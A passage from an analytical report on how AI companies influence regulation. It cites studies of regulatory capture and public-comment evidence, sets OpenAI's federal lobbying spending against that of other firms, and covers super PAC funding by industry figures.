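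Later research points to similar methods. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searched news articles published around major international AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares these methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles can show that companies use a tactic, but they don't reliably show how often it succeeds, and they omit anything journalists didn't discover.

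### Expertise as an explanation

A contributor to Semafor's *Debatable* argues that the government needs AI companies' help because they know things it doesn't about what models can do, how well safety tests work and how training methods are changing. Rules that ignored this knowledge, the contributor says, would at best fail and could do harm. The contributor sees increased lobbying as partly a response to this need, but says that campaign money and the revolving door between government and industry have damaged trust in such cooperation.

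Ian Kalin, the chief executive of TurbineOne, told Bloomberg Government that some people in government, like much of the public, still couldn't tell ChatGPT from Google's Gemini. Officials who know that little would struggle to write rules for frontier models without outside help.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much expertise companies supply. The study examined the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

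This weakens the claim that companies are the main suppliers of evidence. It also weakens some scholars' argument that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, since Tran and colleagues found little sign of that in the comments. Neither finding shows what happens in private meetings, where a company could share or withhold unpublished test results. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed cited how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models.

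Expertise can also be a form of influence. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical knowledge were sometimes less likely to support the most extreme regulation. This could mean that the knowledge prevented bad laws, that the companies providing it steered offices towards weaker regulation, or both.

Some lobbyists describe their clients' aims in less public-spirited terms. Joel Richard of the lobbying firm Invariant told Bloomberg Government that every sector wanted a position in Washington "to secure advantages in the marketplace or to secure government contracts." PYMNTS reported a similar view from Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, that the companies want government support as much as they want to deter regulation. If Kak is right, some results of lobbying would appear in contracts, permits and public investment, and a study of safety laws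 alone would miss them.

### Altman's description of OpenAI's lobbying

In June 2026, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not running a massive lobbying campaign. By total federal spending, that description was fair. OpenAI reported spending $1.2 million on federal lobbying that quarter. By Issue One's figures, this was about a fifth of what Meta spent, less than a quarter of what Google's parent, Alphabet, spent and less than half of what Microsoft spent. In April, Axios had written that the older technology companies had "massive lobbying portfolios." Anthropic, which is much closer to OpenAI in age and business, spent $770,000 more than OpenAI.

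It is less convincing for AI policy alone, because OpenAI lobbies on little else, while Google and Meta divide their budgets among many subjects. *AI companies spend record sums on Washington lobbying* (Taffe, 2026) also reported that OpenAI's spending had almost doubled in a year, to a record in the first half of 2026.

The federal figure also leaves out much of what OpenAI was doing to influence legislation. On 3 June, Altman met House Speaker Mike Johnson, Senator Chuck Schumer, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers to promote the company's plan for federal AI legislation, according to Semafor. Few lobbyists could arrange these meetings, yet they would add little to OpenAI's reported expenses. The company was also putting more of its effort into state legislatures, Politico reported, and the federal total excludes that work.

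### Lobbying and super PACs

Super PACs involve far more money than the newer companies' lobbying. These political groups can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates. Leading the Future, which supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, launched in August 2025 with $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Fortune (2025). By February 2026 it had $125 million, while groups funded by Meta and Anthropic planned to spend $65 million and $20 million, as Moore (2026) reported in *AI Boom on K Street*. The total of $210 million is about 19 times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying in 2025, and twice what 11 large technology companies spent on lobbying on all subjects. The comparison is rough because it sets money raised or promised for an election against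 money spent in one year, and Leading the Future's affiliates had spent only about $5.1 million on federal races by February. Leading the Future had raised $140 million by the summer, according to Common Dreams. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says the company has given nothing to super PACs or candidates, and that Brockman supports Leading the Future in a personal capacity. Brockman and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million to the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc., more than eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025. None of this money counts towards the lobbying expenses that companies report.
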